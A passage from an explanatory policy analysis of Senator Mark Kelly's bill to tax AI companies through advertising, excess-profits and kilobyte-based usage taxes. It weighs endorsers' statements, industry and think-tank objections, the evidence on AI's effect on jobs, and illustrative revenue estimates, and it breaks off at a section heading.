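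Attorney General Kris Mayes says AI will reshape the economy "in ways we can't yet predict" and that Arizona needs to prepare. She thanks Kelly for his leadership and for fighting for the state's workers, but doesn't mention the taxes or any program. Her office has no obvious claim to money from the fund.

None of these officials mentions the unemployment benefit, although it could change more for Arizona's workers than anything else in the bill. Arizona's maximum payment has been among the lowest in the country, and the state raised it to only $320 a week in 2022. For someone who had earned $1,000 a week, that replaces 32 percent of former pay, while Kelly's minimum would be $750. State officials would have good reason to ask who pays the extra $430. If the fund paid, the bill would bring new federal money into Arizona, but if the state had to pay some of it, Arizona employers could face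 higher unemployment insurance taxes.

Governor Stephen Roe Lewis of the Gila River Indian Community, a tribal nation south of Phoenix, supports training for apprentices, new and existing workers and entrepreneurs, and says the bill would include the tribal workforce. He also praises its "consistent monitoring of AI advancements", which Roll Call's account doesn't mention. The council might do this monitoring, since it would consist of AI experts.

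Lewis says it is critical that Congress include tribal governments as it develops AI policies and laws. He is describing good AI legislation in general and doesn't say that Kelly's bill already does this. A tribal member could take a state-run course without the tribe having any say over what it taught or where. The main federal job training law already provides separate grants for tribes and Native American organizations, which Kelly could use as a model. With such grants, the Community could receive money directly and run programs for its own members. Lewis also wants AI policy to protect the environment, which the bill's reported provisions don't address.

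Arizona State University President Michael Crow calls the bill "a critical step forward" and praises its education and training provisions, but doesn't mention the taxes. His university perhaps has the clearest potential gain of any Arizona endorser, because it could teach many of the courses the fund would pay for. Crow says the university is committed to "helping drive" the bill's education and workforce approaches, which reads partly as an offer to carry them out.

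The university also buys from the AI industry. In 2024 it became the first university to partner with OpenAI, giving its staff and students access to ChatGPT. A tax on AI usage could raise the price of that access if OpenAI passed the cost on. The university might therefore receive money from the fund while indirectly paying a little of the tax that finances it. The net effect would depend on grants and tax rates that nobody has published.

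Crow's position has been fairly steady. When he backed the roadmap in 2025, he said of AI, "We have to dive in and figure it out together." Suresh Garimella, president of the University of Arizona, also supported the roadmap, according to the Washington Examiner.

### How many endorsers support making companies pay

The first 17 people quoted on Senator Mark Kelly's list are the seven former officials and executives, such as Raimondo and Sperling, and the ten people discussed above. Seven of the 17 explicitly approve of having the industry pay. Five praise the help for workers without saying who should pay for it, and the other five offer mostly general praise.

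| What the endorser supports | Endorsers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Making companies pay, usually along with the worker programs | Sharpton, Weingarten, Goldman, Sperling, Shirley, Gallego, Romero | 7 |
| The worker programs, with no mention of who pays | O'Brien, McEntarfer, Lewis, Schumann, Crow | 5 |
| The bill or Kelly's leadership in general terms | Raimondo, Ramamurti, Eoyang, Mayes, McLaughlin | 5 |

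McLaughlin is the hardest to classify. He wants to hold technology companies accountable, which the bill does mainly through taxes, but he doesn't mention money. If he is counted as a supporter of making companies pay, the total rises to eight. Under a stricter test the total would be much lower, because only Weingarten uses the word "tax" and only Sperling refers to the "revenue proposals".

None of the 17 names the digital advertising tax, the excess profits tax or the AI usage tax. Their statements are decent evidence that making the industry pay is popular among Kelly's supporters, but give almost no indication of which tax those supporters prefer. Goldman, who likes that the industry would cover the cost, might be just as happy with a single tax on profits, and so might Gallego.

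Endorsers who didn't mention the taxes don't necessarily oppose them. All 17 people endorsed a bill that Kelly had presented as a way to make large technology companies pay, and several gave only a sentence or two. But Kelly's office chose which statements to publish and had no reason to include anyone with doubts, so the proportions don't show how unions, mayors or voters in general feel about the taxes.

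Heather Boushey, an economist who served on President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, discussed the bill favorably in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Supporting Workers in an AI World* (2026). She concedes that there is no consensus on how AI will affect workers, but stresses that the companies set to profit most would pay for the fund. She also points out that the value of companies linked to AI has risen by $27 trillion in three years. However, none of Kelly's three taxes applies to share prices, so a company could become far more valuable without owing more tax.

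If Congress starts to bargain over the bill, the endorsers' reasons matter more than the totals. Nine of the 17 (everyone who didn't mention payment, except McLaughlin) gave reasons that would apply equally well if ordinary federal revenue paid for the same programs. Kelly could probably keep many of those nine if he gave up one of his three taxes. He would have a harder time keeping Romero or Shirley if he gave up all three.

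## Technology companies and the case against taxing AI

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta don't appear to have taken a public position on Kelly's bill. Nor do NetChoice, TechNet, Chamber of Progress or the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), trade groups that often represent technology companies in Washington. Roll Call's report on the bill quotes nobody from the industry. The tax commentator Andrew Leahey criticized the bill in October, mainly over its design, but most published arguments against Kelly's taxes concern his 2025 roadmap or AI taxes in general.

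The companies may see little reason to attack a bill with no cosponsors. They had some warning of it. Kelly said in May 2026 that he'd had a "number of conversations" with AI companies about how they might contribute to his fund, and that a tax was one possibility, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026). He wouldn't describe the others. On September 1, about three weeks before Kelly introduced the bill, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't answered questions about whether they supported the AI taxes other members of Congress had proposed.

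### What AI executives have said about similar taxes

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's 13-page paper from April 2026, lists tax options that governments could consider: higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", higher taxes on corporate income, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", and "taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Two of these come fairly close to Kelly's taxes. A measure aimed at sustained AI returns could be an excess profits tax, and a tax on automated labor might, like his usage tax, make AI more expensive to use. But OpenAI didn't commit to either. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the paper a starting point and not a prescription, according to The Next Web (2026). The passage contains nothing like a digital advertising tax, which could eventually matter to OpenAI because it began testing advertisements in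 ChatGPT in early 2026.

Altman has been more definite about public ownership. Osmonbekov reports that Altman met Senator Sanders in June to discuss a public stake in OpenAI and agreed that the public should own part of AI companies. If the government held shares, it would gain when OpenAI's value rose, even in years without a profit. OpenAI wouldn't have to pay out cash, as it would every year under Kelly's usage tax.

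Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has gone further than Altman on taxes. In 2025 he suggested a 3 percent federal tax on AI companies' revenue from customers' use of their models, with the money "redistributed in some way". He admitted that this wasn't in his economic interest but called it a "reasonable solution to the problem". Kelly's usage tax would depend on the amount of data instead, so if a company cut its prices and usage stayed the same, it would owe less under Amodei's tax but not under Kelly's.

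In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that AI could create "extreme levels of inequality" that would justify a stronger tax policy on moral grounds. He said the tax could apply generally or target the outsize profits of AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). He also made a practical appeal to billionaires, warning that if they didn't support a good version of the tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob", quoted in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). It is unclear from this argument whether he would consider Kelly's bill a good or a bad version.

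Amodei's position in June was more conditional. In a new essay, he worried that governments' early steps were at least a year behind AI's progress. He proposed a universal basic income that governments could finance by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains taxes, but said such an income might become necessary if AI displaced workers widely and permanently reduced the demand for labor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). On the same day, Anthropic committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's economic effects, Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*. That headline is stronger than the company's own policy. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, "new sources of tax revenue" would be needed only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels, and the company says it is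 less certain about the right answers in that case.

As reported, Kelly's taxes would take effect whether or not there was a jobs crisis. Someone could consistently agree with Amodei's June proposal and oppose Kelly's bill as premature, or prefer to raise the money by taxing capital gains instead of AI.

Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has made the clearest offer to pay, saying his company would accept a 10 percent tax on its use of AI tokens. But DuckDuckGo adds AI features to a search engine and has far less at stake than a company that sells AI models. His offer also concerned a token tax and came before Kelly's bill existed.

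### The industry's fight against advertising taxes

Trade groups have long opposed digital advertising taxes. After Maryland adopted the first such state tax in 2021, NetChoice, CCIA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and another internet trade group sued to block it. The tax is 2.5 to 10 percent of a company's revenue from digital advertising in the state, and it applies only to companies with worldwide revenue of at least $100 million.

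The groups argued that the tax violated a federal law that bars states from taxing internet commerce more heavily than similar offline commerce. They also said that Maryland was penalizing companies for business they did elsewhere. Neither argument would be a strong objection to Kelly's bill, because these limits apply to states and Congress can change its own laws. The groups had more success with a free speech claim. In 2025, a federal appeals court found that Maryland had violated the First Amendment by forbidding companies to pass the tax on to customers as a separate, visible charge.

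Their economic objections would still apply to a federal tax. Newspapers, billboard owners and television stations also sell advertising, so taxing only digital advertising would give them an advantage unrelated to AI. Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its revenue from it, so both have reason to resist. Their trade groups would probably revive these arguments if the bill advanced, though the Maryland lawsuit is evidence of how they view advertising taxes and was not a response to Kelly.

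### Would the taxes slow useful investment?

Bloomberg's editorial board accepted much of the concern behind Kelly's bill but opposed AI taxes, mainly because it worried about innovation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), its April editorial on AI taxes in general, predicts that many jobs will disappear entirely but concludes that "trying to hold back the tide is the wrong answer".

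The Tax Foundation, a center-right research group, has developed this argument with historical examples. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, which addresses Kelly's roadmap and not the bill, Muresianu asks readers to imagine taxes designed to slow down railroads in the late 19th century or inventory software in the 1980s. He points out that tariffs on machinery did slow capital growth in American industry in the 1890s. He also cites Federal Reserve research that attributes part of the gap between American and European incomes since 2000 to Europe's lower investment in new technology.

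The possible cost is large because small differences in growth add up. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors technological innovation, cites a forecast that American productivity will grow by only 1.4 percent a year until 2035. In the 1960s, it often grew by more than 3 percent a year. Over ten years, 1.4 percent annual growth would raise output per hour by about 15 percent, while 3 percent would raise it by about 34 percent. The article, published in June 2026 before Kelly introduced his bill, doesn't estimate how much of that additional growth a tax on computing power would prevent.

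ITIF also expects that a tax would push data centers to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, without slowing AI worldwide. Robb, the Arizona columnist, is concerned that a tax under the roadmap would take money AI developers could use to compete with China, because he expects them to put any profits back into their products for a long time. *Democrats pivot on AI*, a more measured commentary on the roadmap from the libertarian Reason Foundation, warns that an industry tax could limit reinvestment if it "grows too large and funds programs of dubious value", and that heavy regulation of AI models could stifle startups.

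These objections are stronger against some of Kelly's three taxes than others. Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center, a nonpartisan research group, explain why in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an August 2026 commentary on AI taxes in general. They argue that a tax on a true windfall doesn't discourage the investment that produced it. Suppose a company will build a data center if it expects to earn at least 8 percent a year, and it ends up earning 15 percent. A tax on part of the extra 7 percentage points wouldn't have changed its decision.

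A usage tax is more likely to discourage something useful. If a hospital pays $1 for an AI system to check a scan and values the check at $1.05, a 10-cent tax would make the check not worth buying. The government would then collect no tax on that scan, and the patient would lose a second opinion.

Critics can reply that an excess profits tax can also do harm. An investor may back ten AI companies expecting nine to fail, and count on one enormous success to cover the losses. The tax would treat much of the successful company's profit as excess. Congress could reduce the problem by setting a high threshold and letting companies deduct past losses, but a higher threshold would raise less money. Robb's concern about investment capital applies less to companies that lose money, because they wouldn't owe this tax.

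Kelly's supporters can fairly say that he wants to fund help for workers and isn't trying to slow AI down. That answers part of Muresianu's argument, which targets policies designed to slow adoption. It doesn't fully answer Gordon and Patel, who point out that any tax on AI use both raises money and slows AI down. A low rate would cause little harm but might not raise enough, while a high rate would discourage the AI use that the revenue depends on. Some advocates of AI taxes want slower automation. The economist Simon Johnson has called a tax on computing power a sensible way to achieve it, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the idea. Kelly hasn't made that argument for his bill.

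### Who would end up paying?

A company that owes a tax can pay it out of profits, raise its prices or spend less on its staff. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government in May that an AI excise tax (a tax on a particular product or activity) would be a "new, regressive tax" because consumers would ultimately pay it. A regressive tax takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people.

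There is good evidence that technology companies pass such taxes on to advertisers. The United Kingdom introduced a 2 percent tax on the revenue of large digital companies in 2020, and Google added a 2 percent fee for advertisements shown there. A small British shop that advertised on Google paid the fee, even though the government had aimed the tax at companies like Google. A shop in Phoenix could well face a similar charge under Kelly's bill.

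The usage tax would spread costs more widely. Gordon and Patel note that because businesses use AI to produce other goods and services, the cost of a token tax can spread across the economy. Kelly's tax uses a different measure but could have the same effect. An insurer might pay it on claims processing, a supermarket on stock planning and a software company on programming, and their customers would pay a little more, though their bills wouldn't mention AI. ITIF adds that higher costs would discourage smaller firms in particular from adopting AI.

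Economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood are open to some AI taxes. In an article for the Brookings Institution, they suggest limiting the damage from such taxes by distinguishing AI that people buy as a final service from AI that businesses use as productive capital. A tax on a personal chatbot subscription would work much like a sales tax, while a tax on AI in a drug laboratory would make research more expensive. The reported provisions of Kelly's bill don't make this distinction. Korinek serves unpaid on an Anthropic advisory council, but Anthropic had no input into the article.

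Bray prefers a broader value-added tax, a consumption tax that businesses collect at each stage of production. Consumers would pay that too, but businesses can normally reclaim the tax on what they buy, so it wouldn't make the insurer's software more expensive. His argument that AI excise taxes tax production is therefore stronger than his point that consumers would pay them.

Workers could also pay through lower wages if companies invested less. But a laid-off worker who received $430 more a week in unemployment benefits would gain far more than she lost through slightly higher prices. For most people who kept their jobs, the bill would be insurance, with a small cost now and help later if they needed it. Whether that insurance is worth the cost depends on the tax rates.

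### Should the tax code single out AI?

Robb asks why AI companies should pay a higher effective tax rate than equally profitable companies in other industries. If AI companies become very profitable, they will already pay more under the ordinary corporate income tax. The Reason Foundation calls the roadmap's fund "targeted redistribution" for the same reason. The Tax Foundation, commenting on two other senators' plans to limit tax breaks for data centers, warns of arbitrary lines between companies that do similar things.

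Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the center-right American Action Forum, sees no need for a new kind of tax. "You still have income, you still have consumption. You can tax them," he told Bloomberg Government. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, replied that the corporate income tax works badly for large multinational companies, so governments need something new whether or not AI is different from earlier technologies.

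The Reason Foundation concedes that telephone companies already contribute to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and broadband service in rural and underserved areas. This precedent shows that Congress can reasonably ask an industry to finance a public purpose connected with its business. It also supports Bray's point about who pays, because phone companies usually add the contribution to their customers' bills.

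Supporters of AI taxes often argue that the tax system already isn't neutral. Ramzanali (2026) writes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that tax preferences partly fund the AI boom and that the industry contributes little to public revenue. The October paper's 34 options include advertising and windfall profits taxes, but it doesn't recommend one approach. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates recently called for taxes on tokens and robots because he thinks the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

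Muresianu disputes the claim that the tax code undertaxes capital. Companies can deduct wages in full immediately, but for many years they had to spread deductions for equipment over several years, which made those deductions worth less. A 2025 tax law let companies deduct short-lived equipment immediately too, though most longer-lived investments still get less favorable treatment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also rejects the claim. In June it wrote that "every part of that story is wrong" about a list of popular ideas on AI and taxes that included this one.

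Muresianu is right about a company's deductions, but Gates has a point once payroll taxes are included. An employer who pays someone $60,000 owes $4,590 in Social Security and Medicare taxes, and the worker owes the same amount. Neither tax applies to a $60,000 software subscription.

The top federal income tax rate is 37 percent on wages but 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, including a surtax on high incomes. Corporations have usually already paid a 21 percent tax on their profits, though, so a shareholder who bore both taxes in full would lose about 40 cents of each dollar, roughly what a highly paid employee loses. Many shareholders bear less because they can delay the capital gains tax until they sell, their heirs may never owe it on gains from before they inherited, and pension funds and charities are mostly exempt. Gordon and Patel's view that the system taxes capital more lightly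 than labor therefore seems right overall, but for some investors the gap is much smaller than the difference between the headline rates.

Gordon and Patel would rather raise taxes on income from capital in general, for example by changing the rules for capital gains and inheritances, than tax AI separately. That would cover a shareholder who became rich from AI chips or from an insurer that had automated its offices, while Kelly's three taxes could miss both. The imbalance between capital and labor is therefore a better argument for broader tax reform than for his particular taxes.

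Analysts also disagree about whether AI will leave the government short of revenue, since the government relies heavily on taxes on work. ITIF calculates that labor's share of national income, now about 57 percent, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in one year before revenue fell. Economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner modeled several scenarios, and Gordon and Patel report that AI reduced projected federal debt in all of them, by 39 to 49 percent of GDP after 30 years. Debt still rose well above its present level. The nonprofit Windfall Trust is more pessimistic. In its worst case, tax revenue in developed countries could fall by 15 percent.

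This dispute matters less to Kelly's bill than to some other AI taxes. His fund is meant for people such as laid-off office workers who struggle to pay their rent, and there can be thousands of them even when a country's total tax revenue rises.

### Is AI already costing people their jobs?

Critics of AI taxes generally accept that some workers will lose their jobs, but doubt that losses will be large or sudden enough to require a new tax. Robb expects companies to explore AI and adopt it gradually, because reorganizing work around it is difficult and risky. ITIF estimates that at most about 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation and expects most people who lose those jobs to find others. Some people in the industry have also become less alarmed, including Altman, who said in May 2026 that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, according to Roll Call.

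When Muresianu wrote about the roadmap, he cited an unemployment rate of 4.4 percent and research by the Yale Budget Lab. The lab measures how quickly the mix of occupations in the American workforce is changing and compares the pace with earlier periods, such as the spread of personal computers. It found changes similar to those from other new technologies. This method would detect a rapid shift across the economy but could miss a serious problem in a few occupations or among one age group.

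Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) cites two more detailed studies as evidence. In one, *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory rated occupations by combining what AI models could do in theory with what people were using Anthropic's Claude to do at work. They then used the government's monthly household survey to compare workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs with workers in jobs that had no measured exposure.

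They found no clear increase in unemployment among the exposed workers since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but they did find signs of weaker hiring. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14 percent compared with 2022, with no similar fall among older workers. The result was only just statistically significant, so it may partly reflect chance. They work for an AI company with an interest in the answer, though it isn't clear which answer would suit the company, since its chief executive has repeatedly warned about job losses.

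The other study found a stronger effect. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Payroll records cover far more people than a household survey, so they are better for studying a narrow age group. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to employment in the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

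The economists compared occupations within the same companies, so a general hiring freeze at one employer can't explain the result. Part of the explanation could be that technology companies hired unusually large numbers of young programmers during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The economists found a similar pattern when they left out technology companies, which makes that explanation less convincing, but other causes remain possible.

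The two studies may both be right. A graduate who can't get hired in an exposed occupation may stay in school, move back home without looking for work or take a job in a café, none of which would raise that occupation's unemployment rate. The evidence so far suggests that AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start careers but hasn't caused mass layoffs. Both studies used data from before the much more capable AI agents of late 2026, so neither is a reliable guide to what happens next.

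Uncertainty about job losses is a reason to question fixed taxes, though it doesn't defeat the case for preparing early. Congress could instead make tax rates or benefits rise automatically with unemployment, an idea that appears in a rival House bill. OpenAI proposed similar safety nets in its April paper. This approach would answer much of the critics' concern about taxing an industry for harm that may never come, but a fund that started collecting only after layoffs began might have little money when workers first needed it.

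Several opponents of AI taxes would also spend more on workers or change the programs that help them. ITIF supports more training and better unemployment insurance. Muresianu wants larger tax deductions for companies that train their staff. He would also weaken the rule that charges employers more for unemployment insurance after they lay people off, because he thinks it makes them reluctant to hire. Raimondo, by contrast, has suggested taxes that penalize layoffs.

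The hiring evidence gives his concern some support, since those most affected so far seem to be people employers never hired. Many of them wouldn't qualify for unemployment insurance, so the paid service jobs in Kelly's bill would probably help them more than its higher benefits.

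## Whether the three taxes fit their purpose

Leahey criticized the bill's design in an October 2026 column for Bloomberg Tax, *Kelly's AI Tax Bill Struggles to Link Tech With Economic Harms*. As the title indicates, the main complaint is that what Kelly would tax is only weakly connected to the damage he wants to repair. Someone could share this objection and still want technology companies to pay for worker programs.

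Kelly's supporters have different ideas about who should pay. If a call center replaces its staff with chatbots, the call center would pay under Gene Sperling's reasoning, because it profits from the displacement, while the chatbot's developer would pay under Jon Shirley's.

The three taxes match Shirley's idea better. Ramzanali sorts 34 possible taxes by who would pay them. Employers would pay taxes on layoffs and robots, while AI companies and their business customers would pay taxes on tokens, advertising and windfall profits. Kelly's three taxes all resemble the ones on AI companies, so the call center would contribute only if its software became more expensive.

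Kelly's other argument, that AI companies owe the public for the knowledge their models learned from, doesn't depend on job losses. It justifies charging the industry but is little help in choosing among taxes on data, advertising and profits.

### A tax measured in kilobytes

Leahey finds the AI usage tax's 10-kilobyte unit odd, among other choices. A file's size is a poor measure of the computing needed to produce it and a worse measure of the human work it replaced.

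A 5-kilobyte memo, about 850 words of plain text, is half a unit, and a 10-megabyte video is 1,000 units. At any flat rate per unit, the video would be taxed 2,000 times as much as the memo, even if the memo were a legal summary that would have taken a junior lawyer a day and the video were a joke made for a friend.

A single rate could hardly suit both the memo and the video. Roll Call reports no rate for any of the three taxes, but suppose the rate here were half a cent per unit. The tax on the memo would be a quarter of a cent, too little for a law firm to notice, while the tax on the video would be $5, which could easily exceed the price of making it. Unless the bill sets separate rates for text, images and video, much of the revenue would come from people making pictures and clips, while a good deal of office automation would go almost untaxed.

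Rounding up would increase the tax on small files. If the bill counted any part of a unit as a whole one, the memo would be taxed as a full unit, and the tax on the video would be only 1,000 times the tax on the memo. A one-sentence reply of 200 bytes would also be taxed as a full unit, 50 times its actual size. A company could avoid most of this effect if the law let it add up a month's data before rounding.

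Whether the tax also covers what people put into an AI system matters even more. Roll Call describes a tax based on "generated data," which suggests that only output counts. The bill's own term, "computational processing," could cover input as well. If a lawyer uploads 2 megabytes of contracts and receives a 5-kilobyte memo, the job counts as half a unit when only output is taxed and 200.5 units when input is taxed too.

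Counting input would bring the tax closer to the work that AI replaces, because lawyers and auditors spend much of their time reading. But it could count the same material many times, because an AI agent often works in many small steps and may process the material again at each one. If an agent took 100 steps and processed a 400-kilobyte file every time, the job would be 4,000 units, compared with about 40 if the law counted the file only once.

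The tax would also depend on file format. An uncompressed picture of about a million pixels is roughly 3 megabytes, or 300 units. Saved as a compressed JPEG, the same picture might be 250 kilobytes, or 25 units. Unless Congress specified when and in what form to measure the data, companies could cut their tax by more than 90 percent while generating just as many pictures.

The kilobyte does have an advantage over the token, because no company can redefine a kilobyte. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief for the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, explain that each AI company defines its own tokens. The same prompt can produce different token counts in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and a company can change its method later. A token tax would thus apply to a measurement that the taxpayer controls.

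But tokens reflect the amount of computing more closely than Kelly's unit does. AI models commonly process a photograph as about 1,000 tokens, roughly as many as 4 kilobytes of English text. Under Kelly's unit, a 1-megabyte photograph would count as much as a megabyte of text, which is longer than most novels. AI providers already track tokens for billing, as Wamhoff and colleagues note, so a token tax might be relatively easy to collect. Congress could address their objection by setting a standard token-counting method in the law, though it would have to update the method as models changed.

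The more basic defense of a usage tax is that it reaches AI companies that have no profits and sell no advertising. It would also raise money as soon as people used AI, while a tax on profits might raise nothing for years. Companies could still avoid part of it. A bank, for example, could run a freely available model on its own computers, where no AI company would be counting the data. Congress could tax the bank directly, but Roll Call describes the bill's targets as the largest technology companies. Roll Call mentions no exemption for uses such as medicine or scientific research.

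### Why tax advertising?

The advertising charge that Senator Mark Kelly suggested in 2025 was limited to AI-powered tools, but the bill's tax isn't. If a plumber buys a search advertisement, the company that sells it would owe the tax whether or not AI had any part in the sale.

The advertising tax has some connection with jobs. AI tools now write advertisements, produce the pictures and decide where to show them, which copywriters, designers and media buyers used to do. Advertising also pays for much of the AI industry's growth, since Meta and Alphabet finance their data centers largely from advertising revenue. As chatbots begin to carry advertisements, the tax would also cover some AI services that people use for free.

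Advertising revenue is still not a good measure of who gains from displacing workers. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI systems run on, has no significant advertising business and would owe little or nothing under a tax on that revenue.

A better defense of the advertising tax is that it would bring in reliable money. American online advertising revenue was about $259 billion in 2024, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry group. If companies large enough to owe the tax received $200 billion of that, each percentage point of tax would raise $2 billion a year. Companies that sell advertising already record this revenue, and Congress wouldn't have to decide what counts as AI.

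The threshold would determine how many companies had to pay. The British digital services tax, which applies to search engines, social media and online marketplaces, exempts groups that earn less than £500 million a year worldwide from those activities. It also lets companies with very low profit margins pay less. A similar low-margin rule in Kelly's bill would answer the objection that a company could owe the advertising tax while losing money.

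Companies would struggle to avoid the tax by moving their offices if it were based on where the people who saw the advertisements were. They could more easily avoid it by relabeling their advertising revenue. An online marketplace that charges a seller $10 for a place at the top of its search results could drop that fee and raise its commission by $10. The seller would get the same placement, but the marketplace would no longer report the $10 as advertising revenue. Congress would need to define advertising broadly enough to cover such payments. It would also need to count related companies together so that a large group couldn't split into companies below the threshold.

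### An excess profits tax on companies that lose money

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax, as Ramzanali wrote in October 2026. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. An excess profits tax on these companies would currently raise nothing, whatever its rate. The companies could still be changing the job market. An AI company that sells its product below cost makes automation cheaper for employers, while its losses mean it owes none of this tax.

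The tax could raise a lot if it also covered the industry's established companies. Ramzanali notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits from AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. Together they earned about $380 billion in 2024. Much of that came from advertising, online shopping, office software and other businesses that predate the current AI boom, so the amount raised would depend heavily on how the bill defines an AI company and its profits.

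If the tax covered only profits from AI, companies could move those profits to other divisions. For example, a company that sells cloud computing and develops AI models could charge its AI division more for computing, which would turn AI profits into cloud computing profits. Taxing the whole company's profits would prevent this, but it would also tax businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

Congress would also have to decide what makes a profit excessive. During the Second World War, American companies could choose to have their profits measured against either their average for 1936 to 1939 or a set return on invested capital. A comparison with past profits would favor Alphabet, which was already very profitable, over a company like OpenAI, whose first real profits would all exceed its past average. A test based on capital would favor the companies that had invested the most. At an 8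 percent allowance, a company with $400 billion invested in data centers could earn $32 billion before owing any excess profits tax.

Deductions could shrink the tax further. For example, a company might earn $60 billion before the cost of new equipment and spend $50 billion on AI chips. If it deducts the chips over five years, its profit this year is $50 billion, and with a $20 billion threshold it would owe tax on $30 billion. If it deducts them all at once, as the 2025 tax law allows, its profit is $10 billion and it would owe nothing. A growing company could therefore postpone the tax for years by continuing to buy chips.

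Under the existing corporate income tax, such rules can greatly reduce what companies owe. The ordinary rate is 21 percent, but Ramzanali cites effective rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon. Those four companies and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Wamhoff and colleagues add that technology companies have been particularly aggressive in using accounting methods that make profits appear to come from low-tax countries, and they expect AI companies to do the same if Congress lets them. An excess profits tax that used the ordinary definition of taxable income would have all the same gaps.

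The best argument for the tax is that it works like insurance for the public. It would cost a struggling developer nothing today but collect a great deal if a few companies later made enormous profits from replacing workers. Gordon and Patel think a true windfall tax does little harm to investment, but they warn that such windfalls are hard to capture under current law and that significant revenue may be years away.

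Experience with oil supports their caution. In 1980, Congress introduced a windfall profit tax on domestic crude oil, based on how far the price rose above a set level. Forecasters expected the tax to raise about $393 billion, but oil prices fell, and it had raised only about $80 billion by the time Congress repealed it in 1988. Forecasts of AI profits are probably even less certain.

### Would the taxes raise enough?

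Kelly's office gave Roll Call no revenue estimate before its story ran. Targeted News Service reported on October 13 that the Congressional Research Service had analyzed the bill. The Congressional Research Service explains legislation to members of Congress, while the Joint Committee on Taxation produces the official revenue estimates for tax bills. The committee doesn't appear to have published one for this bill.

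Repaying the loan is the easiest cost to calculate. If the AI Horizon Fund repaid its initial $30 billion over ten years (an illustrative period), it would need $3 billion a year before interest or any new spending. If the Treasury charged 4 percent interest, equal annual payments would be about $3.7 billion.

Modest tax rates could cover that. The rates in this table are hypothetical, and each calculation assumes that companies and customers don't change their behavior.

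| Tax | Illustrative base | Illustrative rate | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital advertising tax | $200 billion in advertising revenue | 2 percent | $4 billion |
| Excess profits tax | $38 billion in excess profits | 10 percent | $3.8 billion |
| AI usage tax | 600 billion units of data | half a cent per unit | $3 billion |

The profit figure assumes that a tenth of the five large technology companies' 2024 profits would count as excess. The usage figure is based on Google's October 2025 statement that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 6 trillion units a year, and the table assumes that a tenth of these would be taxable. Both bases have probably grown since, and the real usage base would include other companies, so the calculation could be much too high or much too low.

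The higher unemployment benefit would cost far more than the loan. State programs paid roughly $35 billion in regular benefits in 2024 and replaced around 40 percent of the average recipient's former pay. Raising that to 75 percent would add about $30 billion a year, even with no increase in unemployment. This estimate assumes that the benefit has no cap and that the fund pays the whole difference. If the states paid part of it, the fund would need less, but the total cost would be the same.

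On these assumptions, the fund would need almost $34 billion a year for the benefit and the loan alone, and the illustrative rates would raise less than a third of that. Congress would have to roughly triple the rates, to 6 percent on advertising, 30 percent on excess profits and 1.5 cents per unit of data. The tax on the 10-megabyte video would then be $15, and many people would stop making such videos or use a model the tax doesn't cover. Tripling the data tax would therefore raise much less than three times the money.

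The fund would also receive less in a recession, just when it had to pay out more, because more people claim unemployment benefits while company profits and advertising budgets tend to fall. It could save money in good years, but it would start with a loan to repay. Revenue from the AI usage tax might hold up better, especially if companies responded to a recession by automating more.

The three taxes are more useful together than any of them would be alone. The advertising tax could bring in money immediately, the usage tax would cover developers that aren't yet profitable, and the excess profits tax would collect more if those developers became very successful. This argument for having all three would still hold if Congress changed how it measures AI usage. But the taxes would probably pay for everything Kelly promises only if their rates were high or Congress limited the unemployment benefit.

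### What else could Congress tax?

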